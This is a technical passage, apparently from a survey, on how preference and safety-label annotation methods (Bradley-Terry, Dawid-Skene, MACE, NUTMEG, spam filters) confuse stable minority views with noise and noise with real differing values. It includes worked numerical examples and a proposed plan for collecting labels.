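### Two labels from the same person

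*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves a version of the two-worlds result for the methods that developers use. The difference in reward between two answers, A and B, can vary across types of user. The variance is zero if everyone prefers the same answer equally strongly, and large if some people strongly prefer A and others strongly prefer B. The paper shows that no *M-estimator* can reliably recover this variance from anonymous labels, even with unlimited data.

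An M-estimator chooses the values that make the average penalty over the data as small as possible. Maximum likelihood and least squares are examples, and so is the usual way of training a reward model. Each anonymous label adds one penalty if A won and another if B won. With many labels, the average penalty for the pair is:

m × (penalty if A won) + (1 − m) × (penalty if B won)

This expression depends on the annotators only through m. The coin-tossers and the two opposed camps have the same m, so any estimator of this kind gives the same variance for both.

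Pairs of labels from the same person avoid this problem. The two labels can be for different prompts, but the developer must know that the same person gave both. The developer trains a model to predict the probability that a person makes two particular choices, then uses the same comparison for both choices. For the direct and tactful groups, the probability of choosing the blunt answer both times is 0.28, and the probability of choosing first the blunt answer and then the gentle one is 0.16. These add up to 0.44, the overall share of blunt choices. The variance of the choice probabilities is then 0.28 − 0.44², or 0.086, which matches the result from the disagreement gap.

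Dividing the variance of choice probabilities by the squared slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the average reward difference gives an approximate variance of rewards. The approximation works best when people differ only a little. In this example it gives 1.44, while the true value is 1.84. If the average reward difference is zero, the result can't exceed 4, however far apart the camps are, because the variance of choice probabilities can't exceed 0.25.

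Using different prompts avoids the problem of memory, but the model then has to extrapolate from similar comparisons to repeats of the same one. This should work well for a general preference, such as one for blunt answers. It would probably miss a stable reaction to one particular answer, which only showing that answer again can reveal.

The paper uses the estimated variance to correct DPO. In a simulation with three equally common types of user, the average reward was highest towards the two ends of the range of answers. Ordinary DPO favoured answers in the middle, while the corrected version favoured the ends.

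However, the correction can't guarantee finding the answer with the highest average reward. Suppose everyone prefers A by a reward difference of 1, so A wins 73% of comparisons. If instead one person in ten prefers A by 10 and the rest don't care, the average difference is still 1, but A wins only 55% of the time. If one person in a hundred prefers A by 100, A wins 50.5% of the time, and if that minority prefers B by 100 instead, A wins 49.5%. As the minority gets smaller and its preference stronger, these two populations become impossible to distinguish using anonymous choices. The paper proves from this that no method can learn even the ranking of answers by average reward from such data. Two labels per person help, but they determine only the mean and variance of the choice probabilities, and the average reward depends on their whole distribution.

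### Annotators with no preference

A third population would also split 50/50. Its members have no preference between A and B, but the form requires an answer, so they guess. Saravanan and colleagues analyse all three populations together and ask what a developer could learn by repeating questions or letting annotators abstain.

| Population | Forced choices | Contradict themselves when asked twice | Choices if they may abstain |
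|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed camps | 50/50 | never | half A, half B |
| Preferences that change at random | 50/50 | half the time | half A, half B |
| No preference | 50/50 | half the time | everyone abstains |

A developer needs both repeated questions and an option to abstain to tell the three populations apart. Asking the same annotators the same questions again distinguishes the opposed camps from the other two populations, but it doesn't separate people with no preference from people whose preferences change at random. An option to abstain identifies the people with no preference, but the developer still can't tell the opposed camps from people whose preferences change at random.

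Real populations are mixtures of these cases, and Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly which mixtures fit a given set of labels. Suppose 70% of forced choices go to A. It may be that no annotator would abstain if allowed to, or that 40% prefer A and the other 60% are guessing, with half of the guesses going to A. The gap between the two disagreement rates could therefore be anything from zero to 42 points.

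Now suppose the developer repeats the question and finds that annotators contradict themselves 22% of the time. Different annotators disagree 42% of the time, so the gap is 20 points. The developer then knows how much of the disagreement is stable, but not why annotators are inconsistent. At one extreme, 48% of annotators always choose A, 8% always choose B, and the remaining 44% have no preference and guess, contradicting themselves half the time. At the other extreme, every annotator has a preference on each occasion, though it may change between occasions, and nobody would ever abstain. Collecting more labels averages out preferences that change at random, while a large number of abstentions suggests that the developer should ask a clearer question or leave the pair out of training.

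This analysis assumes that people without a preference guess A and B equally often. Biased guesses make forced choices even less informative. If 60% of annotators have no preference and pick whichever answer comes first 80% of the time, and the other 40% are evenly divided, an answer that always comes first will win 68% of comparisons. Showing the answers in random order would fix this, but not a habit of picking the longer answer when in doubt.

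There is some evidence that forced choices hide indecision. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read pairs of chatbot answers. Annotators who disagreed about which answer was better were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two at least twice. That fits with guessing, but a difficult comparison would also make people look back and forth before forming a real preference.

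Repeats and abstentions are too expensive to collect in large numbers for every pair. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method for deciding whether a pair needs averaging, personalisation or a better question on 360 simulated pairs. Each pair had 512 anonymous labels, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 labels with the option to abstain. Only a rule that used both repeats and abstentions could reliably tell the three cases apart, but the simulation followed the theory's assumptions, and real datasets have far fewer labels per pair. Their general guarantee requires about 37,000 repeats of every pair to classify 1,000 pairs correctly with 95% confidence, when each pair is at least 0.1 from the cut-offs on a scale from 0 to 1. This bound is cautious and the true requirement is probably much lower, but a developer with a normal budget should estimate averages over many pairs rather than diagnose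 each one.

Saravanan and colleagues also note that a stable difference may have nothing to do with values. A misread instruction or a false belief, like Ana's about the Great Wall, widens the gap between the two disagreement rates just as a difference in taste does.

### How one experiment managed without identities

An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two annotators comparing cups of coffee at different temperatures. One liked iced coffee and the other liked it hot, and the data did not record who made each choice. A model that assumed a single annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them wanted, but a model that assumed two annotators recovered both preferences.

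This second model started as two copies of one model, with a little random noise added to make them differ. It treated each choice as coming from one copy or the other with some probability, and training adjusted both copies to predict the choices as well as possible. It is therefore an M-estimator fitted to anonymous labels, the kind of method that supposedly can't succeed.

Dumoulin and colleagues succeeded because they assumed that there were exactly two annotators and that each followed the Luce choice rule, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model. The impossibility proofs, by contrast, allow any population, including one in which people's choices about one pair are unrelated to their choices about another. The Luce rule fixes how random an annotator's choices are, given their tastes. It also links the pairs, because an annotator's preferences for hot over lukewarm coffee and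 for lukewarm over iced determine their preference for hot over iced. A mixture of two such annotators generally breaks this link, which can reveal that there is more than one.

The sign can be very faint. In the example of the direct and tactful groups, 62% of all annotators choose the blunt answer over the vague one, and 68% choose the gentle answer over the vague one. If a single Bradley-Terry model described everyone, 43.4% would choose the blunt answer over the gentle one, while the true figure is 44.0%. The developer would need about 97,000 anonymous comparisons of each of the three pairs for this difference to reach two standard errors. If the developer already knows the overall split between the blunt and gentle answers, the disagreement gap would reach two standard errors with about 30 annotators who repeat that comparison.

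Even a clear discrepancy would not prove that two groups exist, since a single group that doesn't follow the Bradley-Terry formula could produce the same 44%. Chidambaram and colleagues recommend using choices among three answers, which give a stronger signal but also depend on assumptions about the form of people's rewards.

The coffee experiment was easier than this example because the two tastes were sharply opposed and the cups differed in only one respect. The same approach failed when Dumoulin and colleagues tried it on text, with one simulated annotator who preferred short sentences and another who preferred long ones. They describe finding groups of annotators without knowing who made each judgment as an open problem, and suggest recording an identifier for each annotator if possible.

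### A plan for collecting labels

A developer could get most of the necessary information from ordinary comparisons by planning who judges what. This plan uses 100 annotators, who make 120 judgements each:

| Part of the plan | Judgements |
|---|---|
| 4,000 pairs of answers, each judged by two annotators | 8,000 |
| 1,000 of those pairs, judged again by the same two annotators | 2,000 |
| 20 other pairs, each judged by all 100 annotators | 2,000 |
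| Total | 12,000 |

At a dollar per judgement, it would cost about $12,000.

Each label should carry a code for the person who gave it. The code takes almost no effort to add and needn't reveal anyone's name. The developer needs it to connect a person's choices across different pairs, which grouping models require, and to use repeated labels.

**Overlapping items.** Knowing who gave each label is not enough if annotators have no items in common, as in PRISM. In this plan, the 4,000 pairs with two annotators show how often annotators disagree. The developer should keep changing which annotators are matched, so that the shared pairs connect the whole workforce. The 20 pairs that everyone judges help to show which annotators think alike, especially if the two responses in each pair differ in something people may disagree about, such as bluntness or length. Twenty such pairs would be ample to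 distinguish groups that differ as much as the direct and tactful groups.

The 1,000 repeated pairs show how often annotators contradict themselves. Suppose different annotators disagree on 35% of pairs and the same annotators contradict themselves on 25%. The 10-point gap implies that the variance between annotators in their choice probabilities averages 0.05 across pairs. The standard error of the gap would be about 1.2 points if all the judgements were independent, and somewhat larger in practice because each annotator contributes many judgements.

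The developer should pick the pairs to repeat at random, wait several days so that annotators are less likely to remember their earlier choices, and swap the positions of the two answers. Someone who always clicks on the left would then contradict themselves every time. Each annotator repeats about 20 pairs, which is too few for a precise score but enough to notice someone who is guessing. Repeating pairs also protects people with unusual tastes, because an annotator who often disagrees with others but rarely with themselves is probably not careless.

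The developer should count disagreements directly rather than estimate the variance from the share of annotators who chose each answer. Saravanan and colleagues show that squaring an observed share biases the variance estimate downwards when there are few labels. With three anonymous labels per pair, if the population is split evenly into two completely opposed camps, the estimate would average only two-thirds of the true variance.

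**An option to abstain.** Annotators should have one button for saying that two answers are equally good and another for saying that they can't judge. Either answer will do in the first case, but the second may mean that the pair needs an expert. Some people will abstain to save effort, so the form could ask anyone who abstains which answer they would pick if they had to.

The developer doesn't need a separate set of repeats to account for abstentions. If a choice of A counts as 1, a choice of B as −1 and an abstention as 0, the covariance between a person's two answers to the same question still measures stable disagreement. On this scale, the covariance is four times the variance of the choice probabilities if nobody abstains. The repeats also show whether the same people abstain each time or anyone might abstain on a given day.

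Finally, the developer can use the repeated pairs to decide where to ask annotators for their reasons. On some of the 1,000 pairs, one annotator will choose A twice and the other will choose B twice. Annotators choosing at random would produce about 125 such pairs, and annotators split evenly between two completely opposed camps would produce about 500. Asking both annotators to explain their choices on these pairs could reveal whether they differ in taste, in how they read the instructions or in what they believe to be true. For example, the interviews with the psychiatrists who rated mental health replies uncovered two different rules for scoring "boundaries".

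## When differing values are recorded as noise

Few datasets contain repeated labels, so developers usually rely on a statistical model or a filtering rule to decide which disagreements are errors. Many of these methods measure carelessness by distance from the majority, so they misclassify a consistent minority of annotators as careless.

### A minority that looks unreliable

In the earlier example of a 70/30 split over bluntness, the majority rates an answer v and the minority rates it −v, with a random error of variance 0.1 added to each rating. Both groups' ratings average zero across answers, so all the annotators are equally severe, and a model that groups people by severity alone puts them all in one group.

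Mignemi and Manolopoulou's mixture model also estimates each annotator's reliability, the inverse of their residual variance. If every answer has many ratings and all annotators start with equal weight, the initial scores are 0.4v. The majority's opinion differs from these scores by 0.6v and the minority's by 1.4v, so the residual variances are 0.36 + 0.1 = 0.46 and 1.96 + 0.1 = 2.06. The model therefore estimates that the majority is more than four times as reliable and gives its ratings more weight. This moves the scores closer to the majority's opinion and further lowers the minority's estimated reliability.

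| Stage | Item score | Residual variance, majority | Residual variance, minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.40v | 0.46 | 2.06 |
| Reweighted once | 0.83v | 0.13 | 3.43 |
| Reweighted twice | 0.97v | 0.10 | 3.97 |
| Final | 0.98v | 0.10 | 4.01 |

The model may well put the minority in a separate component, but it will estimate that component to be 40 times less reliable than the majority's, even though the two camps are equally consistent. Someone who gave random ratings with the same spread as everyone else's would have a residual variance of about 2.06, so the model would score that person as twice as reliable as a sincere member of the minority.

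The model's intraclass correlation is also misleading. It is about 0.43, but the ratings of two randomly chosen annotators correlate at only 0.15. The proof that this index is a lower bound assumes that annotators' residuals are independent, and here they aren't.

A developer can check for this error by correlating the ratings that the supposedly unreliable annotators gave to the same answers. In this example, the minority's ratings correlate at 0.91, while those of random clickers would correlate at about zero.

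### Models that assume one correct label

When labels are categories, developers often use a competence model, which assumes that each item has one correct label and scores annotators by how often they give it. Most such models are based on one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes a Bayesian version and applies it to anaesthetists' ratings of patients and dentists' ratings of teeth. The model gives every annotator an error matrix, a table of how often that person uses each label for items of each true category.

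Suppose ten annotators label 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. Seven have a lenient standard and three have a strict one, and all ten apply their own standard perfectly:

| Number of answers | Lenient annotators (7) | Strict annotators (3) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 40 | safe | unsafe |
| 30 | safe | safe |

Dawid and Skene fitted the model with the EM algorithm, which here works as follows:

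1. Guess the true labels, usually by majority vote at first. Here, 30 answers are unsafe and 70 are safe.
2. Compare each annotator with the guesses to fill in the error matrices. The lenient annotators make no mistakes. The strict annotators recognise every unsafe answer but call 40 of the 70 safe answers unsafe, an error rate of 57%.

The next guess gives more weight to annotators with better matrices, but here every label stays the same. The model assigns three of the ten annotators low accuracy at recognising safe answers.

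Competence models can discount a minority's labels even more than a majority vote would. Suppose two annotators from a strict minority call a new answer unsafe, and one lenient annotator, whose accuracy the model estimates at 95%, calls it safe. A majority vote would label the answer unsafe. The model gives it a 94% probability of being safe, because it has learned to give little weight to the strict annotators' "unsafe" labels.

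The labels don't show that the lenient standard is right. If two camps are exact opposites, the labels fit equally well whether the larger camp is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Pullin and colleagues' software uses a prior equivalent to about eight imaginary labels, 60% of them correct. This favors the interpretation in which most annotators are accurate. Pullin and colleagues say the aim is to find each item's true class only to the extent that one exists.

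*Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Ibrahim and Fu, 2021) proves that the error matrices are identifiable, apart from the naming of the categories, if every category has some annotators who rarely put other items in it. The proof also assumes that annotators' labels are independent once the true label is known, and the strict annotators violate this assumption. On the 70 answers that the model considers safe, any two of them always give the same label, but if their errors were independent at a rate of 57%, they would agree only 51% of the time. Checking this agreement is a simple way to find out whether "errors" are a shared standard.

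### MACE and spam

MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, is a simpler model that many researchers use to detect spam. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, designed it for crowdworkers who click quickly to earn more. It describes each label as follows:

1. The item has one true label.
2. With a probability called the annotator's competence, the annotator copies the true label.
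3. Otherwise the annotator is spamming, and picks a label from a personal habit that has nothing to do with the item, such as always choosing the first option.

MACE cannot represent an annotator who reads the item carefully and comes to a different conclusion. In the example, the strict annotators label all truly unsafe answers "unsafe", along with 57% of the safe ones. MACE can produce those percentages only if their competence is 0.43 and they click "unsafe" whenever they aren't paying attention. It therefore treats the three annotators as spamming more than half the time, even though they never made a mistake by their own standard.

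Hovy and colleagues also offer a prior that favours competences near 0 or 1, reasoning that hardly anybody tries "a little". This prior suits a workforce of diligent people and cheats, but it makes partial disagreement about standards harder to represent.

The model works well for questions with right answers. Hovy and colleagues tested it on three language tasks with expert-supplied answers, such as deciding which of two events happened first. With the prior, MACE's competence scores correlated with annotators' accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91. An annotator's average kappa with others correlated with accuracy at 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13. MACE's labels were also slightly more accurate than a majority vote on two of the tasks and equally accurate on the third. These results are a good reason to use MACE for factual labels, but they provide little evidence about tasks on which experts would also disagree.

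### Attentive and casual users

A recent competence model applies the same idea to comparisons. Chatbot companies sometimes show ordinary users two answers and ask which they prefer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, want to separate users who read the answers from users who click at random. They can't ask people to repeat questions, so they propose generating the two answers with different language models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user should pick the stronger model more often:

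P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + attentiveness × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is the rate at which fully attentive users pick the stronger model, and attentiveness runs from 0 to 1. For one pair of models in the experiments, μ was 0.74. With that value, a user who picks the stronger model 62% of the time has an attentiveness of 0.5.

The main version of the method assumes that μ is the same for everybody. Suppose a careful user likes the weaker model's style and picks the stronger model only 40% of the time. Fitting that rate would require a negative attentiveness, and the nearest value allowed is zero, the same as for someone tossing a coin. Cai and Li recognise that μ may vary and suggest clustering users first or taking their prompts into account. They attribute the variation to users asking about different things, but two users with the same prompts could also differ in taste.

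Cai and Li tested the filter with 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. Keeping the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness raised the trained chatbot's win rate against its original version by 1 to 6 percentage points in the main experiments. But a single reward model determined the preferences of all the attentive users, so there was no minority with different preferences for the filter to remove. When the two answers came from the same model, μ was 0.5 and filtering did not improve the win rate.

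### Voting and discarding contested items

Developers can erase a minority's preferences from the data without using a statistical model. Suppose 70% of annotators always choose answer A over answer B and 30% always choose B. The table shows what happens over many such pairs, each judged by a random set of annotators. The last column is the difference in reward between A and B that a Bradley-Terry model would learn from the remaining labels.

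| Labels used for training | Share favouring B | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator per pair | 30% | 0.85 |
| Majority of three | 22% | 1.29 |
| Majority of five | 16% | 1.64 |
| Unanimous threes only | 7% | 2.54 |
| Unanimous fives only | 1.4% | 4.24 |

Hiring more annotators makes the problem worse if the developer takes a vote, and discarding contested pairs makes it much worse. The reward model also learns a stronger preference for A than the population has. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data annotation research, argues that voting silences minorities in this way, and that accuracy measured against the voted labels hides how badly a model serves them. A developer who tested a reward model only on pairs where all five annotators agreed would find it almost perfectly accurate, although 30% of people disagree with it.

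### Removing annotators who disagree

Many projects instead remove the annotators who agree least with the others. Like discarding contested items, this raises agreement regardless of label quality, and Hovy and colleagues point out that there is no natural place to stop until only one annotator is left. In the population with a 70/30 split, a minority annotator agrees with a randomly chosen colleague about 30% of the time, while someone who labels by coin toss agrees 50%. The filter would therefore remove the whole minority before removing anyone who labels by coin toss.

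Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested such filters on two datasets that still included people whom earlier researchers had identified as spammers. In DICES-350, 123 people, including 19 spammers, judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. In the other dataset, 207 crowdworkers, including 40 spammers, answered a survey about their work. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by MACE competence, by average kappa and by CrowdTruth, a measure of agreement that allows for ambiguous items, then removed more and more people from the bottom of each ranking.

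On the survey, no filter ever classified people more accurately than the rule "nobody is a spammer". On DICES-350, MACE and kappa did slightly better than that rule only when they removed less than 10% of annotators, and they did best at 2% to 4%. Further removals moved the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5%.

The filters failed partly because they are designed on the assumption that spammers are erratic. Most of the spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with others fairly often, so agreement filters tend to keep that person and remove sincere dissenters. In simulations, all the filters worked on random clickers, but most failed on people who always gave the most common answer.

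This evidence depends on who counted as a spammer. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) describe the screening in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. Their 350 conversations are evidently the same set, since they were left with 104 annotators, which is 123 minus 19. They flagged people who disagreed with others unusually often, often repeated the same response, or worked unusually fast or slowly, then inspected those people's answers by hand before excluding anyone. Repeating an answer was one way to be flagged, so the finding that recognisable spammers give fixed answers is partly a result of the screening. Some of the 19 may also have been sincere dissenters, in which case the filters remove more genuine opinion than Fleisig and colleagues estimated.

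It is safest to filter annotators on evidence other than disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using the time they spend on each item and test questions with unambiguous answers. Having people label some items twice would also help, though someone who always clicks "safe" would pass that test.

### NUTMEG

Another remedy is to keep a competence model but allow more than one correct label. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) changes MACE in one respect, by giving each item a separate true label for every subpopulation of annotators. A competent annotator copies the label of their own subpopulation. In the example with 100 answers, if the developer specifies which annotators are strict, the model can give all ten annotators a competence near 1 and infer different true labels for the two groups on 40 answers.

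Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, with 150 annotators, 500 items and five labels per item. About 80% of annotators belonged to a majority and 20% to a minority. The two groups had opposite opinions on some items, and annotators sometimes answered at random. As the share of contested items rose, MACE, majority voting and three other methods got steadily worse at recovering the minority's opinion. NUTMEG recovered most of it and was nearly as good as the others at recovering the majority's. Its competence scores correlated at 0.81 with the annotators' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

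Recovering a small group's opinion takes many more labels per item. In a second simulation, the groups disagreed about 20% of items and annotators answered at random 10% of the time. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item recovered its opinion with 92% accuracy, though copying the majority's opinion would already have been right 80% of the time. When the minority made up 10%, even 15 labels per item were not enough to reach 92%. The main difficulty is that five randomly chosen annotators include nobody from a 10% minority for 59% of items. Assigning some minority annotators to every item would cost less than buying more labels at random.

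The third experiment used real ratings of how polite or offensive short texts were. Ivey and colleagues grouped the annotators by gender, age, race or education, trained language models to predict each group's labels, and compared the predictions with labels from annotators whose labels were not used in training. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than training on MACE's labels, majority votes or unprocessed labels. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues claimed in an earlier draft's abstract that NUTMEG significantly improves trained models, but they left this claim out of the published abstract.

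### When the groups are wrong

NUTMEG needs the developer to supply the groups. Ivey and colleagues did not test it with the wrong groups, but the result is fairly clear from the model's structure. Suppose a developer groups annotators by age, but the strict and lenient annotators are spread evenly across ages. Each age group then has a lenient majority, so the model gives every group the lenient label, and strict annotators get low competence scores, as they do in MACE.

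Groups that only partly match the difference in values can fail just as badly. Suppose 45% of older annotators and 15% of younger ones are strict. Age strongly predicts strictness, but strict annotators are a minority in both groups. NUTMEG would find no disagreement between the groups and would score the strict annotators in both as partly spamming. It preserves a minority opinion only if most annotators in one of the supplied groups hold it.

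The result for offensiveness may be a real case of this. Ivey and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the demographic groups did not differ systematically. They read the texts and found most of them highly subjective. For example, some people may take offence at an encouraging message that contains vulgar language. If annotators differ consistently over vulgarity but not by age or race, NUTMEG cannot separate their opinions.

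### Who finds a chatbot conversation unsafe?

Homan and colleagues measured in unusual detail how much demographic groups differ. They had 252 annotators in the United States and India judge 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful, with 60 to 104 annotators per conversation. The annotators answered questions about different kinds of harm, and the researchers combined the answers into one verdict of safe, unsure or unsafe.

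In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 annotators, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black annotators, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators. A single label would hide that difference. But although this example was chosen to show a racial divide, using a separate label for each racial group would still mean treating at least 9 of the White annotators and 7 of the Black annotators as mistaken.

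Homan and colleagues analysed the ratings with Bayesian multilevel models that give each annotator a baseline strictness and each conversation a baseline level of danger, then add demographic terms. Race and gender had no clear effects on their own, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White annotators to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. Indigenous annotators responded most strongly to how harmful experts considered a conversation, though there were only ten of them. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while the rise for White annotators was 11 percentage points. The paper also reports a strong effect of age but contradicts itself about the direction. It says in one place that older annotators gave fewer "safe" ratings and in another that younger ones were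 more likely to say "unsafe".

The study leaves unclear how much demographics matter overall. A model with only the baselines for annotators and conversations explained 58.8% of the variance, and adding demographics raised this to 60.4%. Demographics could still matter more than this small increase suggests, because the annotators' baselines already include any constant difference between groups. Without the baselines, the other terms accounted for 28% of the variance. But those terms include the phase of data collection, and the third phase had more harmful conversations, so part of the 28% reflects differences between conversations rather than people.

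The models with demographics also score much better on an estimate of how well they would predict new ratings (−47,374 against −56,412, where higher is better), but they may not actually predict better. The score is a sum over all ratings, and 44 annotators had not reported their race. If the demographic models left these annotators out, they had about a sixth fewer ratings to predict, which would account for roughly all of the improvement.

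Comparisons between models fitted to the same annotators are more informative. For the conversations that experts had graded by harm, adding interactions between race and the other characteristics improved the score by 6 points, while allowing each annotator to respond differently to harm improved it by 39. Individual differences seem to matter more than these combinations of demographic traits, although both gains are small compared with the total score of about −26,500.

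Most of these models can only model a rating by adding the annotator's strictness to the conversation's danger, as Homan and colleagues acknowledge. They can show that one group is stricter than another, or more sensitive to harm, but they would miss two groups that worry about different kinds of conversation. Combining the questions into one verdict makes such groups harder to find, because concern about misinformation and concern about racism are both recorded as "unsafe".

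### Demographic groups or inferred groups?

The alternative is to infer groups from the labels themselves. Cucco and colleagues report that the ten annotators in their study of racist comments had similar backgrounds, yet the model still split them into two groups, which differed most over comments that mixed politics with implied hostility. Grouping the annotators by demographics would probably not have separated them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.389, which Krippendorff would call unreliable, but all ten annotators followed their own group's scale closely.

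Inferred groups can also improve predictions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how much they agree and trains a model to predict each cluster's labels. This method predicted subjective labels better than training on majority votes or modelling every annotator separately, and it needed less computing than separate models. Clustering is a sensible compromise because one annotator's labels are often too few to learn from and a majority vote discards too much disagreement.

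Demographic groups have practical advantages over inferred ones. A developer knows them before seeing any labels, so they can be used even when no two annotators judge the same item. They also let the developer see who is being outvoted, and a new user can be placed in a group without labelling anything. Inferred groups require many shared items, and it may be unclear who outside the workforce they represent. But collecting demographic data intrudes on people's privacy, and some groups will be tiny. Ivey and colleagues describe earlier findings as mixed, with demographics explaining much of the variation in some datasets and very little in others.

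Inferred groups seem a better starting point than demographic ones for keeping sincere minorities from being scored as careless. The groups need to contain people who judge alike, and demographics are only a rough guide to that. A developer could check that the inferred groups predict labels held back from the grouping, then supply the groups to NUTMEG, an option that Ivey and colleagues suggest but have not tested. Demographic data would still be useful afterwards for checking whether a group the developer is about to outvote or remove consists mostly of, say, older women or people from one country.

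## When noise is recorded as differing values

Models that look for subgroups can also mistake noise for differing values. Suppose a model finds that a fifth of annotators judge differently from the rest, and the developer trains a separate reward model for them. If those annotators were guessing or had misread the instructions, the new reward model will learn preferences they don't hold.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should find out whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion.

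### Four kinds of label

| Kind | What the annotator is doing | Test | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | answering without an opinion | ask again later | discard the label or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | forming an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | reword the item without changing its meaning | ask a better question |
| Measurement artifact | misreading the item or misusing the scale | look for illogical ratings, and change the order | fix the task or screen annotators |
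| Genuine preference | expressing a view they hold | check that it survives the other tests and fits their related views | train on it |

The categories have no sharp boundaries. Someone who prefers answer A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be reasonable. Non-attitudes and constructed preferences can also look identical in the data, since both produce inconsistent ratings. To separate them, Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether anyone could plausibly have an opinion about the item.

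### How often annotators contradict themselves

They applied these ideas to PRISM and to a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 chatbot requests was, from 0 to 100. They called a pair of similar items inconsistent if one annotator's scores for the two differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

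These rates are weak evidence that preferences were missing. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the score differences. If the differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, 32% of them will be larger than that in either direction, whatever caused them.

The PRISM figure is also uncertain. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, there were 43,933 similar pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of them were inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain the difference. The larger set probably consists mostly of different answers to the same prompt, because PRISM participants rated several models' answers to each opening question. The task was designed to collect different scores for those answers. Even in the smaller set, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers.

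In PluriHarms, many similar requests are supposed to get different scores. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, of each of 5,692 requests, and kept at most two versions of any one request. The 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs Ghafouri and colleagues themselves considered one request more harmful. In one of the four, for example, one request is about how a school records grades, and the other is about what personal details it keeps about its students. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" differences were in the direction Ghafouri and colleagues expected. Without those, the rate of inconsistency would be about 20%.

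They judged the other three pairs to be equivalent:

| Subject of both requests | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Annotators whose scores differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

One annotator gave the first reactor request 100 and the second 0, which is hard to explain as a considered view. But the average also fell by 15 points, so the annotators as a group may have seen a real difference. The first request mentions ignoring alarms, while the second is about maximising power. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. In a follow-up survey with reworded items, two of only 15 participants (about 13%) were inconsistent.

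The Goldman Sachs pair has a different problem. Nearly everyone scored both requests close to zero, so there was little room for inconsistency. Similarly, an annotator who picks scores at random between 90 and 100 can never be inconsistent by the 15-point rule.

### The 44 conflicting ratings

In a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator had given conflicting scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average.

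| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | a standard greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | an answer that merely repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | an answer agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

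The 57% is the share of non-attitudes among 44 cases selected because their scores conflicted. This selection excluded stable preferences, so the figure doesn't estimate the share of non-attitudes among all PRISM labels. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this, but they don't report how many identical answers received similar scores. If PRISM contained 1,000 cases of identical answers in total, the 25 non-attitudes would be 2.5% of them.

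They also classified the cases themselves. They put all 18 greetings and similar exchanges in the non-attitude category, along with seven of the eight factual questions, but none of the other 18 cases. They take this pattern as evidence that the categories are meaningful. However, they classified each case partly by its type of content, so some such pattern was almost inevitable.

Some of the 44 may be identical answers shown together rather than repeats over time, because after the opening turn PRISM showed participants two answers from the same model side by side. One of the 44 replies to a user who gave thanks for investment advice, and another comes in the middle of a political argument. It is unlikely that anyone typed these messages twice and got the same answer both times. Someone who expected to choose between two answers might well have given them different scores even if they were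 identical. Four of the nine published examples also include a score of exactly 50, which could mean that the annotator never moved the slider.

### Does filtering change the labels?

Ghafouri and colleagues next asked whether inconsistent annotators affect the final labels in PluriHarms. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

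inconsistency ratio = variance of scores within the theme / expected variance for random sets of the annotator's scores

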